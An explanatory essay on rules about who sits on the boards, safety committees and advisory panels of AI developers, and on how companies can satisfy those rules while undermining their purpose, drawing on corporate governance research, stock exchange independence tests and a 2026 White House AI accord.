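# Composition Rules for AI Developer Boards and Safety Advisory Panels, and How They Are Gamed

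## The bodies that oversee AI developers and the rules on who may sit on them

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make most decisions about training, testing and release themselves. The company's board of directors, committees of that board, panels of outside advisers and, in some cases, a trust oversee those decisions. A *composition requirement* is a rule or public promise about who must, or must not, sit on such a body. These requirements come from laws, agreements with public authorities and the companies' own promises. They may call for members who have no ties to the company, know a certain subject, come from different backgrounds, or represent people affected by AI systems.

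Composition requirements are appealing partly because outsiders can check them. A company rarely publishes what its directors said about a model before its release, but it does publish their names, and anyone can look up where they have worked. This information is only indirect evidence of good oversight. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) concluded in *How to design an AI ethics board* that most of a board's value depends on its members and on their willingness and ability to pursue its mission, and outsiders cannot judge willingness from a biography. A company can therefore satisfy the wording of a requirement by appointing people who do little to serve its purpose.

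### Four kinds of body

Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets strategy and approves the largest transactions. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and new directors eventually took over the board. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) interprets the episode as a failure of the nonprofit board model and argues that directors need the support of safety teams that the chief executive does not control.

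Directors have even less room to act when one shareholder holds most of the votes. In 2026 Meta's board negotiated with the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, over a new class of shares that he had enough votes to approve on his own. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*, which draws on a company filing, the three directors in charge of the talks discussed resigning if he refused to make concessions. Under the resulting compromise, Zuckerberg may sell a limited portion of his shares without losing voting power, and he agreed to remain a California resident for eight years.

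A board committee is a small group of directors that the full board assigns to a subject such as accounts, pay or safety. It has whatever powers the board or the company's charter grants it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can require safeguards or stop a model's release. Boards also often form a committee when the chief executive has a personal interest in a decision. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla set up special committees of independent directors to negotiate a possible merger, with two directors from SpaceX and three from Tesla, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*.

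In a trust, trustees hold rights or property for a stated purpose. They can oversee a company if they hold the right to elect its directors. For example, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of Anthropic's board and have no financial stake in the company. Such trustees act through the directors they elect rather than managing the company themselves, so rules about who may be a trustee affect the company indirectly.

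An advisory panel is a group of outsiders whose advice the company need not follow. Its members can put pressure on the company by speaking publicly or resigning. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, only partly fits the definition, because its members are outsiders but its rulings on content bind the company. Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with that power, and added that if Meta disobeyed a ruling, the worst legal consequence would be liability under a contract.

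All of these bodies depend on what employees report to them. At OpenAI in 2024, as Caputo described it, a Preparedness Team studied dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided which cases to send to the leadership and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated yearly, and the company's framework gave members no protection against removal. Even independent directors therefore learned much of what they knew about a model's risks through people the chief executive had picked.

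### The elements of a composition requirement

Suppose that an AI developer adopts this rule for the safety committee of its board:

*To keep decisions on releasing models free of commercial pressure, at least three of the committee's five members must hold no shares in the company and must not have worked for it in the past five years. The board will confirm each year that they qualify. The rule applies from 1 July, except for ninety days after a member leaves. While the committee falls short, the company will release no new model.*

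The rule is invented, and more complete than most real ones. It has seven elements.

| Element | What it settles | In the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | What the rule is for | Release decisions free of commercial pressure |
| Required attribute | What must be true of a member | No shares, no employment in the past five years |
| Number or share | How many members must have the attribute | Three of five |
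| Who decides | Who judges whether members qualify | The company's own board |
| Deadline | When the rule starts to apply | 1 July |
| Exemptions | When it does not apply | Ninety days after a departure |
| Consequence of breach | What happens if the company falls short | No new releases |

The rule is meant to ensure that members are free from commercial pressure, which no register records, so it tests for shareholdings and past jobs instead. How well the test serves that aim depends on how the rule is drafted. A member whose consulting firm earns most of its income from the developer would pass this test.

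Who judges whether a member has a required attribute can matter as much as the attribute itself. Under *self-certification*, the company or body that a rule binds judges its own compliance, and company law gives that judgment considerable weight. In Delaware, section 144(d)(2) of the General Corporation Law, part of a 2025 revision, concerns deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a personal interest. If a listed company's board has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, the courts presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger must rebut the presumption with "substantial and particularized facts", as quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026). The board's finding is not final. In the Cloudflare case, on 16 October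 2026, a Delaware judge provisionally blocked a share plan that a special committee had considered. The decision drew attention mainly for what it said about alleged improper influences on that committee.

A rule that halts releases when it is breached gives the company a strong reason to fill the seats. If the rule sets no consequence, the company loses only some reputation, and only if somebody notices the breach.

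### Independence, expertise, diversity and representation

Most composition requirements on AI developers concern one of four attributes. Independence means that a member has no financial or personal ties that could bias their judgment in favor of the company or its managers. Expertise is knowledge, from study or work, of the matters the body considers. Diversity means that members differ in characteristics such as gender, race, nationality or profession. Representation means that a member speaks for the interests of a group outside the body.

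Independence, expertise, diversity and representation are separate properties, and a body can have one and lack another. Independence concerns a member's relation to the company, while expertise concerns what the member knows. Diversity is a property of the membership as a whole, and representation depends on the members' relation to people outside the body. Five retired professors of machine learning from the same university, none with any tie to the developer, would make an independent and expert panel with little diversity and no claim to speak for anyone affected by the product.

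Some of the attributes also conflict. Many of the people who know the most advanced models best learned about them by working for a developer, often with shares as part of their pay. A strict test of independence therefore shrinks a pool of experts that Schuett and colleagues already described as scarce. A delegate who must answer to a trade union or a patients' association is less free to follow their own judgment.

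### Where the requirements come from

As of late 2026, the requirements on AI developers come from four main sources. The first is stock exchanges, whose listing rules generally require a majority of independent directors but exempt some companies. These rules cover Meta, Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI developer xAI. An exchange can enforce them, ultimately by removing a company's shares from trading.

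State attorneys general can extract requirements when a company needs their consent or wants to end a lawsuit. OpenAI accepted several in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. Outside AI, Paramount's head, David Ellison, promised a News Editorial Independence Board for CNN and CBS News, with detailed membership rules, to settle a suit by California and eleven other states against Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. The Korea Times' *Think an 'independent' editorial board will protect CNN from political meddling?* (2026), an opinion column, says the board will have five active or retired journalists with at least ten years' experience, no more than two of them affiliated with the same political party. They must be in place within six months of the deal's closing and can be removed only for good cause. The column's main complaint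 is that the board lacks authority, and it quotes William Grueskin, a former deputy managing editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, as saying that the board "has no power, no authority". The board does not yet exist, so that is a prediction, but precise membership terms clearly don't give members power by themselves.

The third source is a company's charter, the founding document it files with the state. Anthropic's arrangements for its trust are based on its charter. A charter binds the company until those with the necessary votes amend it.

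The rest are voluntary promises, which cover nearly all advisory panels and internal groups such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Legislatures have so far focused on other matters. In its survey of the field, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists state laws on transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. It also lists a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose principles include strong corporate governance.

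### Design choices on membership

Schuett and colleagues drew up the fullest early list of options for designing an ethics board, which they defined as any collective body, inside or outside the company, intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior. They divided membership into six questions: how members join, how they leave, how many there are, what characteristics they have, how much time they give, and whether the company pays them.

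Schuett and colleagues considered a board's initial appointments especially important. Google appointed two controversial people to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019; employees petitioned for their removal, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it. Meta used a formation committee to choose the first members of its Oversight Board. Schuett and colleagues often recommend this approach because appointments take time and knowledge. A board that then picks its own new members is more independent, since the company cannot change the board's direction by filling seats as they open. They wanted removal to require a special majority and a special reason, and never to be based on a member's substantive decisions. Caputo later made a similar case for safety teams inside companies, using the Federal Reserve as his model. Its governors serve staggered 14-year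 terms, and a president can remove them only for cause.

The boards in the paper ranged from eight members, at Google, to 22, at Meta. Larger boards can take on more cases and include a wider range of people. Discussion is easier on smaller boards, but a single conflict of interest matters more. The paper lists expertise, diversity, seniority and public perception as characteristics of members. It includes public perception because a company may want celebrities for their glamour. It treats the representation of marginalized communities as part of diversity, although a member who resembles a group is not obliged to speak for it. None of the external boards required full-time work, and Axon's had two official meetings a year. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while members of Meta's board reportedly earned six-figure sums.

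Schuett and colleagues offered all this as a toolbox. They argued from a handful of cases and did not measure whether any choice reduced risk. Their six questions also don't cover who verifies that members have the characteristics the company promised, which is one of the elements in the table above.

Since 2023, the more consequential changes in oversight have taken place in and around boards of directors. OpenAI set up its independent safety committee in 2024, and Anthropic's trust has been gaining power over the company's board in stages. Meta's Oversight Board remains a point of reference. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of that board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require.

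### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the six companies to having a safety committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

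Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that the signatories committed to. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check the monitoring, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Each also agreed to designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the teams, receive reports from them and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

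The only word in that passage about who may serve on the committee is "independent", which it does not define. It also sets no number of members, does not mention expertise, and names nobody to judge whether a committee qualifies. A listed company might use its exchange's definition of independence. Another might designate directors who represent its largest investors, and nothing in the passage would rule them out. The Accord also leaves each company to choose its own auditor. It neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

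A breach has no formal consequence either. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance (The National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies could "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026).

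The National Law Review makes a reasonable case for a short text, arguing that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete as models change and that the Accord at least endorses the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. That argument applies better to testing methods than to membership, since what counts as a financial tie to a company does not change with each new model. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, and could define such ties in that process, although Crowell & Moring warns that this cooperation may raise antitrust concerns.

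Deadlines came later, when administration officials met the companies on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They made a weaker commitment on the committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord. The reported terms include no criteria for the committee's members, so each company can decide which of its directors are independent.

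## How a rule about members can be met while its aim is missed

A company that signed the White House Accord could fill its safety committee with directors who pass any ordinary test of independence but almost never object to a release. Critics would probably call that gaming, but people use the word for anything from fraud to doing no more than the rules require.

A narrower definition is more useful. Whoever selects the members *games* a composition requirement if the members satisfy its wording, their selection defeats the purpose that the rule's author gave for it, and a choice that served that purpose was available. The invented rule above, meant to keep commercial pressure out of release decisions, would still admit a consultant who depends on the developer for income. If the developer appointed that consultant when it could have found someone equally able without such a tie, it gamed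 the rule.

### What does not count as gaming

If a rule requires one security expert on a panel of twelve, a company would be gaming it by appointing a former head of sales at a security firm, who fits the wording but knows little about security. A company that appoints one good security expert and no more is only doing the minimum under a weak rule, which is not gaming. The panel may well overlook security problems, but the appointment serves the aim as far as the rule goes, and getting more security expertise on the panel would take a stricter rule.

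An honest choice can also turn out badly. Suppose a company appoints a retired regulator with a long record of refusing licences, and she then approves everything the company proposes. No other candidate had looked more likely to object. Judging the company fairly means using the evidence available when it made the appointment, since otherwise every silent director would count as proof of gaming.

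Lawful use of an exemption falls outside the definition of gaming because the company does not claim to meet the requirement. Stock exchanges exempt a *controlled company*, in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors, from some of their independence rules. A controlled company that openly uses the exemption may end up with a weak board, but the fault is in the exchange's rule. The case is less clear if several shareholders agree to vote together only to qualify. If the exemption is meant for owners who really do control a company together, these shareholders are gaming the exemption, though not the independence rule itself.

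### Intent and other borderline cases

The definition leaves out motive. A chief executive may sincerely believe that a friendly board gives better advice, and recommend friends for that reason. His good intentions do not make the resulting board any better at overseeing him. Outsiders can seldom prove a motive, so a definition that required one would leave most cases undecided. The term "ethics washing", which Schuett and colleagues use for ethics principles that serve mainly as a public relations tool, does imply a motive.

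"Gaming" should describe the appointment, and a claim that the company intended the result needs its own evidence, such as internal messages about why it preferred one candidate. The word may still seem to accuse companies of bad faith without evidence, since one might say that only a person who is trying to win can game anything. That objection has some force, but it is partly answered by the requirement that a better choice was available, because a company that carelessly passed over a better candidate is at fault even if it had no plan.

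It is harder to tell whether a developer has gamed an independence rule when qualified candidates are scarce. If everyone who understands a subject has worked for the developer, appointing a former employee does not game the rule, because no better choice existed. Outsiders usually do not know how widely the developer searched, so the developer should have to show whom it considered.

When a rule has no stated aim, critics can only compare the result with what they think the rule was for, and the company can reply that it had something else in mind. A rule may also have several aims. If it is meant to ensure both expertise and independence, appointing a brilliant engineer who holds shares in the company might be a defensible compromise, unless an equally good engineer without shares was willing to serve.

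A board can also lose its independence gradually. Each new director may look like a reasonable choice, but after ten years the chief executive has had a say in choosing all of them. The appointments together defeat the aim of independence even though no single one does, and the board could have chosen somebody else at each vacancy. It makes more sense to judge such a board as a whole than to judge each appointment separately.

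### Seven routes

Companies can meet a composition requirement and miss its aim in at least seven ways:

- Choose the most agreeable of those who qualify. The formal test removes some candidates, and the appointer picks among the rest by temperament or friendship.
- Define the attribute loosely. "Experience in AI" can cover both a person who has trained large models and a person who has invested in them.
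- Certify oneself. A company that judges its own compliance can resolve doubtful cases in its own favor.
- Add seats instead of replacing members. The newcomers satisfy the count, while the existing majority continues to win the votes.
- Meet the deadline at the last moment. The new members arrive after the important decisions, or too late to prepare for them.
- Move the decision to another body. The committee with the required members stays in place, but managers settle the matter elsewhere.
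- Withhold time, staff or information. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can delay what it sends to an ethics board, hide the important part in long documents, or use its funding as leverage.

The last two methods do not change the membership, so checking members' biographies would not reveal either one. Choosing agreeable people is also hard to detect, because every member does qualify.

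### A model of selecting agreeable members

A small model of the author's own, which uses no data from real boards, shows how much selection alone can affect whether a board objects to a bad decision. A company must choose four members from twenty candidates, all of whom pass an independence test. Each candidate has a fixed chance of objecting to a bad decision, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Members decide separately whether to object.

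If the company chooses four candidates at random, their average chance of objecting is 0.50. The chance that all four stay silent is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so at least one objects about 94% of the time. If the company instead takes the four most agreeable, their chances of objecting are on average 1/21, 2/21, 3/21 and 4/21, or about 0.12 overall. At least one of them objects only about 39% of the time, even though this panel, like the first, is fully independent on paper.

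| Outcome for a bad decision | Four at random | Four most agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| At least one member objects | 94% | 39% |
| At least three members object | 31% | under 1% |
| At least one objects, if all react to the same evidence | 80% | 19% |

The second row matters when the panel decides by majority. The third replaces the assumption that members decide separately with the assumption that they all see the same evidence and differ only in how much they need before they object. In that case, nobody objects unless the least agreeable member does. This lowers both figures, but the gap between the panels remains wide.

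The result depends on the size of the pool. If only eight people qualify, the four most agreeable include at least one objector 71% of the time. If a hundred qualify, the figure falls to 9%. A loose definition of the attribute therefore helps a company by admitting weaker candidates and giving it more people to choose from.

The model also assumes that the company knows exactly how agreeable each candidate is. If the company knows only which ten candidates are the more agreeable half, and picks four of them at random, at least one of the four objects 69% of the time. The effect shrinks much further if the candidates hardly differ: when their chances of objecting all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, selection lowers the chance of at least one objection only from 94% to 89%.

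Two other simplifications are harder to put in numbers. The model leaves out how members may grow bolder with experience on the panel, or more loyal to colleagues they have come to like. It also leaves out objections to good decisions, so it does not distinguish between a company that avoids a quarrelsome candidate to prevent needless delay and one that does so to escape scrutiny.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

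No database records how likely a director is to object, so *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) uses the dates directors joined, which company records do show, to estimate how much influence chief executives have over their boards. It calls a director *co-opted* if he or she joined after the current chief executive took office, and measures a board's co-option as the share of its directors who are co-opted. The reasoning is that chief executives usually influence who joins, even when a committee makes the nomination, and that those directors may feel some loyalty in return.

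The data covered large, medium-sized and small listed US companies from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% had joined after the chief executive. The two shares were almost unrelated. Independence stayed at about 69% however long a chief executive had served, while co-option rose as newcomers replaced earlier independent directors. The drift described above therefore did not show up in the usual measure of independence.

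Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs when their companies' shares lag behind the market. This link weakened by almost two thirds when co-option rose by one standard deviation, or 32 percentage points, from its average. The same increase was associated with about 7% higher pay for the chief executive, roughly $345,000 a year, and about 3% higher capital investment. There was only weak evidence that it loosened the tie between the chief executive's wealth and the share price. These estimates compare each company with itself over time and control for company size, the chief executive's tenure and the share of independent directors. The share of independent directors had no detectable effect of its own on whether poor results led to dismissal.

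Coles and colleagues then separated the independent directors who joined after the chief executive from those already on the board. Boards with more of the newcomers showed weak oversight, much like co-opted boards in general. Boards with more of the longer-serving independent directors linked the chief executive's dismissal more closely to performance and paid the chief executive less.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here because a powerful chief executive might obtain both a friendly board and high pay. Coles and colleagues therefore used a 2002 rule change, in which the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required boards to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short generally added new independent directors, who by definition joined under the current chief executive, so a rule meant to strengthen oversight also increased co-option. In this test, co-option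 had a clear effect on pay but only a marginally significant effect on dismissals, and its effects on investment and on the link between wealth and share price were indistinguishable from zero.

These findings show that a board can satisfy an independence rule by the route the model describes, but they don't prove that the companies gamed the 2002 rule, because nobody recorded which other candidates were available. The exchanges had tried to close that route to compliance by requiring nominating committees made up only of independent directors. In 1998 about 54% of the companies had no nominating committee or had the chief executive on it, and by 2010 only 1.9% did. Co-option still predicted weak oversight after Coles and colleagues accounted for this. A chief executive who has left the committee can still suggest names and approve the final list.

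The measure has limits. Coles and colleagues had to treat any departure before the age of 60 as forced, since companies often describe dismissals as voluntary. A director's joining date is also only a rough guide to who chose them. Directors who joined after the chief executive took office count as co-opted, even if a critical investor forced them onto the board. At a company whose founder has always been chief executive, such as Meta, nearly every director counts as co-opted, so the measure cannot separate loyal directors from the rest.

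Later research has mostly confirmed that co-option weakens oversight. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from its executives. The link was stronger where a co-opted director sat on the pay committee and where a clawback was more likely to be used. Hasan and Miah (2025), in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, reviewed 30 articles, some of which associate co-option with misstated accounts and corporate misconduct. However, *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-option to more innovation and argues that managers who fear dismissal less will take on riskier research.

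This disagreement matters for AI developers because shareholders may gain when a secure chief executive takes long-term risks, but a safety committee exists partly to check such risk-taking. The evidence on co-option applies only by analogy, since no study in this group measured whether a board would stop a dangerous product. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025), the number of co-opted directors in American companies has been rising since 2002.

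### Giving outsiders some of the appointments

If the problem is that the company chooses the members, an obvious remedy is to let someone else choose. Suppose that, in the model, an outsider fills one of the four seats without regard to agreeableness, and the company fills the other three with the most agreeable people left. At least one member then objects 63% of the time, compared with 39% when the company fills every seat. The chance that three of the four object stays below 2%, so a single outside appointee can raise an alarm but will rarely win a vote. Choosing members by lot would have the same effect without needing a trustworthy outsider.

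Italy has tried this remedy on a large scale. Most Italian listed companies have a controlling shareholder who could otherwise elect the whole board, including its independent directors. *Enhancing Board Monitoring Tasks* (De Masi and Zorzi, 2020) describes how a 2005 law, passed after a series of financial scandals, changed this. Shareholders vote for lists of candidates, called slates. The slate with the most votes takes most of the seats, but at least one seat goes to the first candidate on the runner-up slate, as long as that slate's backers have no links with the controlling shareholder. Investors can pool their holdings to submit a slate, and generally need 2.5% of the shares, or 0.5% in the largest companies.

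The law guarantees minority shareholders the chance of a seat, but an investor still has to find candidates and submit a slate. In 2018, 110 of 218 listed companies had a director elected by minority shareholders. Diligent's *Italian activists face unique battle for board seats* puts the share at 56.1% in 2021. Assogestioni, the Italian association of asset managers, does much of this work and checks candidates for competence and independence before proposing them.

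De Masi and Zorzi studied the largest listed companies from 2008 to 2017 and found that boards with minority-elected directors were more engaged in monitoring. The effect was larger when institutional investors, such as pension and investment funds, had elected those directors. In earlier work that they summarize, companies with a director elected by institutional investors had stricter rules on related-party deals, which controlling shareholders can use to take money out of a company, and minority-elected directors dissented more often than their colleagues.

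Dissents are easy to count, but the count doesn't show why a director dissented. *Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2016) collected cases from 2003 to 2016 in which Italian directors voted against a board decision or resigned in disagreement. It cautioned that a director may dissent for selfish reasons or to get attention. *Disclosing Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2018) offers firmer evidence that independent and minority-elected directors do something useful. It found that companies with such directors disclosed more, especially when the directors were well qualified. Share prices moved when the information came out, which suggests that investors did not regard it as trivial.

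A study of dividends distinguishes more clearly between the effects of independent directors and those of directors elected by minority shareholders. A controlling shareholder may prefer to keep cash in the company, where managers can spend it on projects that suit that shareholder. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2019) reports that payouts could fall when independent directors made up at least a third of the board, whereas minority-elected directors made dividends larger and more likely once they held at least 15% of the seats. The average Italian board has about ten members, so 15% means two directors, one more than the law guarantees.

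These studies cannot rule out that better-run companies attract minority directors in the first place. Such directors are more common in large companies, and Assogestioni decides where to submit its slates. *List Voting and the Role of Minority Shareholders at Controlled Companies* (Passador, 2019) recommends the system for other countries but cautions that no firm conclusions are possible without experience there.

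### Objections to outside appointment

An outsider who appoints some of the members chooses from the same small pool of qualified people as the company does, and probably knows less about which of them are competent. Assogestioni reduces this problem by vetting candidates for many companies at once. An AI developer's outside appointer would need a similar organization that understands both the technology and the candidates' financial ties.

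The new appointer may also capture the seat, as when an investor with a small stake uses a director to extract benefits for itself at the expense of other shareholders. De Masi and Zorzi report that this does not appear to have happened in Italy, and they partly credit Assogestioni. Capture would take another form at an AI developer, where minority shareholders can restrain a founder who enriches himself but have as much to gain from an early release as he does. The Italian results are therefore good evidence that it matters who appoints a director, but weak evidence that investors should appoint the people who oversee safety.

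Seats for different constituencies may divide a board into factions. Marchetti and colleagues warn that dissent can polarize a group and reduce trust among directors. If managers and other directors respond by settling matters before the meeting, the outside appointee keeps the seat but loses influence. ECGI's *Italian slate voting and semi-dispersed corporate ownership* describes a different kind of conflict at the insurer Generali, where two rival slates competed for a majority of the seats. One was the company's own slate, which included the current chief executive. The case shows that slate voting can become a contest for control, but not that one reserved seat splits a board, because Italian slate voting normally does not work this way.

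The company's own slate at Generali points to another weakness. A board that nominates its successors takes back much of the choice that slate voting gives to shareholders. The minority keeps its seat, but the outgoing directors can influence who fills the others. *Voto di lista e lista del consiglio uscente* (Calvosa, 2024) traces how board-nominated slates began abroad and spread to Italy, where Article 12 of the recent Capitali Law now deals with them.

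A veto is a milder alternative to outright appointment. De Masi and Zorzi describe a proposal by the legal scholars Bebchuk and Hamdani that lets the controlling shareholder elect certain directors but lets outside investors block them. The outside investors alone then decide whether those directors serve again, so a director who wants another term has no reason to please the controlling shareholder. Israel adopted this system, and Britain has a version with only the veto.

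For an advisory panel, it also matters who chooses the people who appoint its members. Schuett and colleagues explain that the trustees who manage Meta's Oversight Board formally appoint its members. This puts some distance between Meta and each appointment, but Meta chose the trustees. Other board members and the general public can suggest candidates, which widens the pool, but the trustees still make the choice.

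### Fixed terms and protection from removal

Protection from removal helps most when a member disagrees with the company after joining. If managers can dismiss a critic at once, even the members of a well-chosen panel will learn to keep quiet. A rule that allows removal only for cause, such as misconduct or a serious breach of duty, prevents this. But it also protects members whom the company chose because they never object. If the company has filled the panel with such members, the rule makes them harder to replace.

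How well a for-cause removal rule protects members also depends on which causes it lists and who decides whether there was cause. "Loss of confidence" would let a company remove anyone who disagreed with it. Requiring "a finding of misconduct by an outside arbitrator" would prevent this.

A fixed term protects a member only until it ends. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can be reappointed twice, so most have a reason to consider what whoever decides on renewal will think. A single longer term would remove that reason. But it would also keep a poorly chosen member on the panel for longer, and because AI changes quickly, some members' knowledge would go out of date.

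Fixed terms can also limit the loyalty that builds up over the years. Coles and colleagues tested a version of their measure that gave more weight to co-opted directors who had served longer, on the theory that their allegiance and influence grow with time, and found broadly similar results. But every expired term creates a vacancy, and if the chief executive influences who fills it, regular turnover gives him more appointments and removes the directors who were there before him. Fixed terms therefore work best when someone outside the company appoints the members. Staggering the terms so that only a few seats open each year also prevents any one appointer from replacing the whole panel at once.

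## What "independent" means and which ties the tests leave out

Anyone appointing an independent member must first decide what the member should be independent of. A director can have ties to the company's managers, its investors, the businesses that trade with it, or the AI industry as a whole, and a person without one of these ties may still have the others.

A director can be independent of management but not of investors. For example, a partner in an investment fund that owns 8% of an AI developer may never have worked there, barely know the chief executive and be willing to vote to dismiss him after a bad year. But her fund profits if the developer releases its next model before its rivals release theirs. She would suit the committee that sets the chief executive's pay, but not a safety committee meant to keep commercial pressure out of release decisions.

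| Independent of | Ties that would defeat it | Treatment under the exchange tests |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A recent job at the company, an executive in the family, friendship with the chief executive | Jobs and family ties disqualify; the board judges friendships |
| Investors | A large shareholding, or a job at a fund that has one | No bar in itself |
| Customers and suppliers | A job at a firm that sells the company chips or computing power | A bar above a money threshold |
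| The industry | Shares in rival developers, or a career that depends on the industry's growth | No specific test |

The exchanges wrote their tests mainly to secure independence from management. In its rules for listed companies, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) gives this as its reason for not treating ownership of "even a significant amount of stock, by itself" as a bar to independence. That suits the exchange's purposes, because a large shareholder loses money when managers overpay themselves or falsify the accounts. But an AI developer that borrows the definition for its safety committee gets a test designed for a different danger. OpenAI has its own definition.

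### How the exchange tests work

The NYSE says it requires an independent majority to improve board oversight and reduce damaging conflicts of interest. To qualify as independent, a director must pass a list of fixed tests, and the board must also find that the director is independent.

Directors fail the fixed tests if they have worked for the company in the past three years, or if a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time. They also fail if they or a close relative received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company during any twelve months of those three years. Board fees and most pensions don't count towards that limit. Other tests cover recent ties to the company's auditor and cases in which one of the company's executives helps set pay at a firm where the director is an executive.

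The last fixed test concerns trade. A director fails if he currently works for a firm whose payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the past three financial years. For a chip maker with revenue of $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion, so one of its employees could pass this test as a director of an AI developer that buys $1.9 billion of its chips a year. A consultant whose firm earns $900,000 of its $1 million revenue from the company would also pass, because the payments are below $1 million, although the firm could hardly survive without that client.

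Nasdaq's list has the same three-year period and $120,000 limit, but its trade test covers only a director who is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of the other firm. The threshold is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. The consultant would fail at Nasdaq if he owned his firm. The chip maker's executive would pass more easily, since payments to the chip maker could reach $5 billion without exceeding the threshold.

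Neither exchange derived these numbers from evidence about when a tie starts to affect judgment. An earlier version of Nasdaq's rule set the limit on payments to a director at $60,000, according to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final Nasdaq Corporate Governance Standards*. The NYSE proposed a five-year look-back in April 2003 and later shortened it to three years. FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards* explains that the shorter period was in one respect stricter at first, because the five-year version would have ignored every tie from before the standards took effect.

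Under the NYSE's rules, a director who passes the fixed tests is independent only if the board also "affirmatively determines" that he or she has no material relationship with the company. The exchange tells boards to consider all relevant facts, and its examples include commercial, consulting, charitable and family relationships. Nasdaq requires the board to decide whether a relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgment. This step lets a board reject people the fixed tests miss, such as the consultant or the chip maker's executive. But the board is certifying its own members, so directors judge a colleague they may like, largely on the basis of what that colleague tells them.

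The fixed tests leave even large gifts to charity to this finding. Under the NYSE's rules, a donation to a tax-exempt organization does not count as a payment, so a company could give $50 million to a university whose president sits on the company's board without triggering the trade test. The company would have to disclose the gift if it exceeded 2% of the university's revenue, and the NYSE reminds boards to consider whether such a relationship is material.

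Some committee seats require more than the ordinary independence test. Members of audit committees, who oversee the accounts, may not take consulting fees from the company. Before a director joins the pay committee, the board must consider the sources of that director's income. Neither exchange requires a safety committee, so neither has written a stricter test for one. This gap matters because chief executives have used their freedom over committees the rules did not cover. In large American companies before 2003, finance committees had far fewer independent members when the chief executive helped assign directors to them.

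A newly listed company has a year to reach an independent majority, and a controlled company need not have one.

### Delaware judges ask about the case at hand

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts judge a director's independence separately for each decision. A director might be able to judge a merger impartially but not a lawsuit against an old friend. The exchange tests give a director one status for all purposes, at least until the next annual review.

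The 2003 case *In re Oracle* shows how far the two approaches can diverge. Shareholders of the software company Oracle had accused four directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares while knowing that results would disappoint. The board gave two new directors, both professors at Stanford University, the power to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. They wrote a report of more than 1,100 pages and recommended dropping the case.

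The accused directors had close ties to Stanford. One taught there and had taught one of the two investigators, another was a graduate and major donor, and Ellison had given the university millions of dollars and discussed giving more. The investigators did not depend on any of these people for their pay or jobs. The judge, Leo Strine, still held that the investigators had failed to prove their independence, because people also act from friendship, gratitude and loyalty to an institution. The report left out several of the ties, which came to light only when the shareholders' lawyers obtained evidence from the other side.

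Strine did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith. In 2004, after the case went ahead, he ruled for the accused directors, so the professors' recommendation may well have been right. Their ties were a reason to distrust the process but did not show whether its result was correct.

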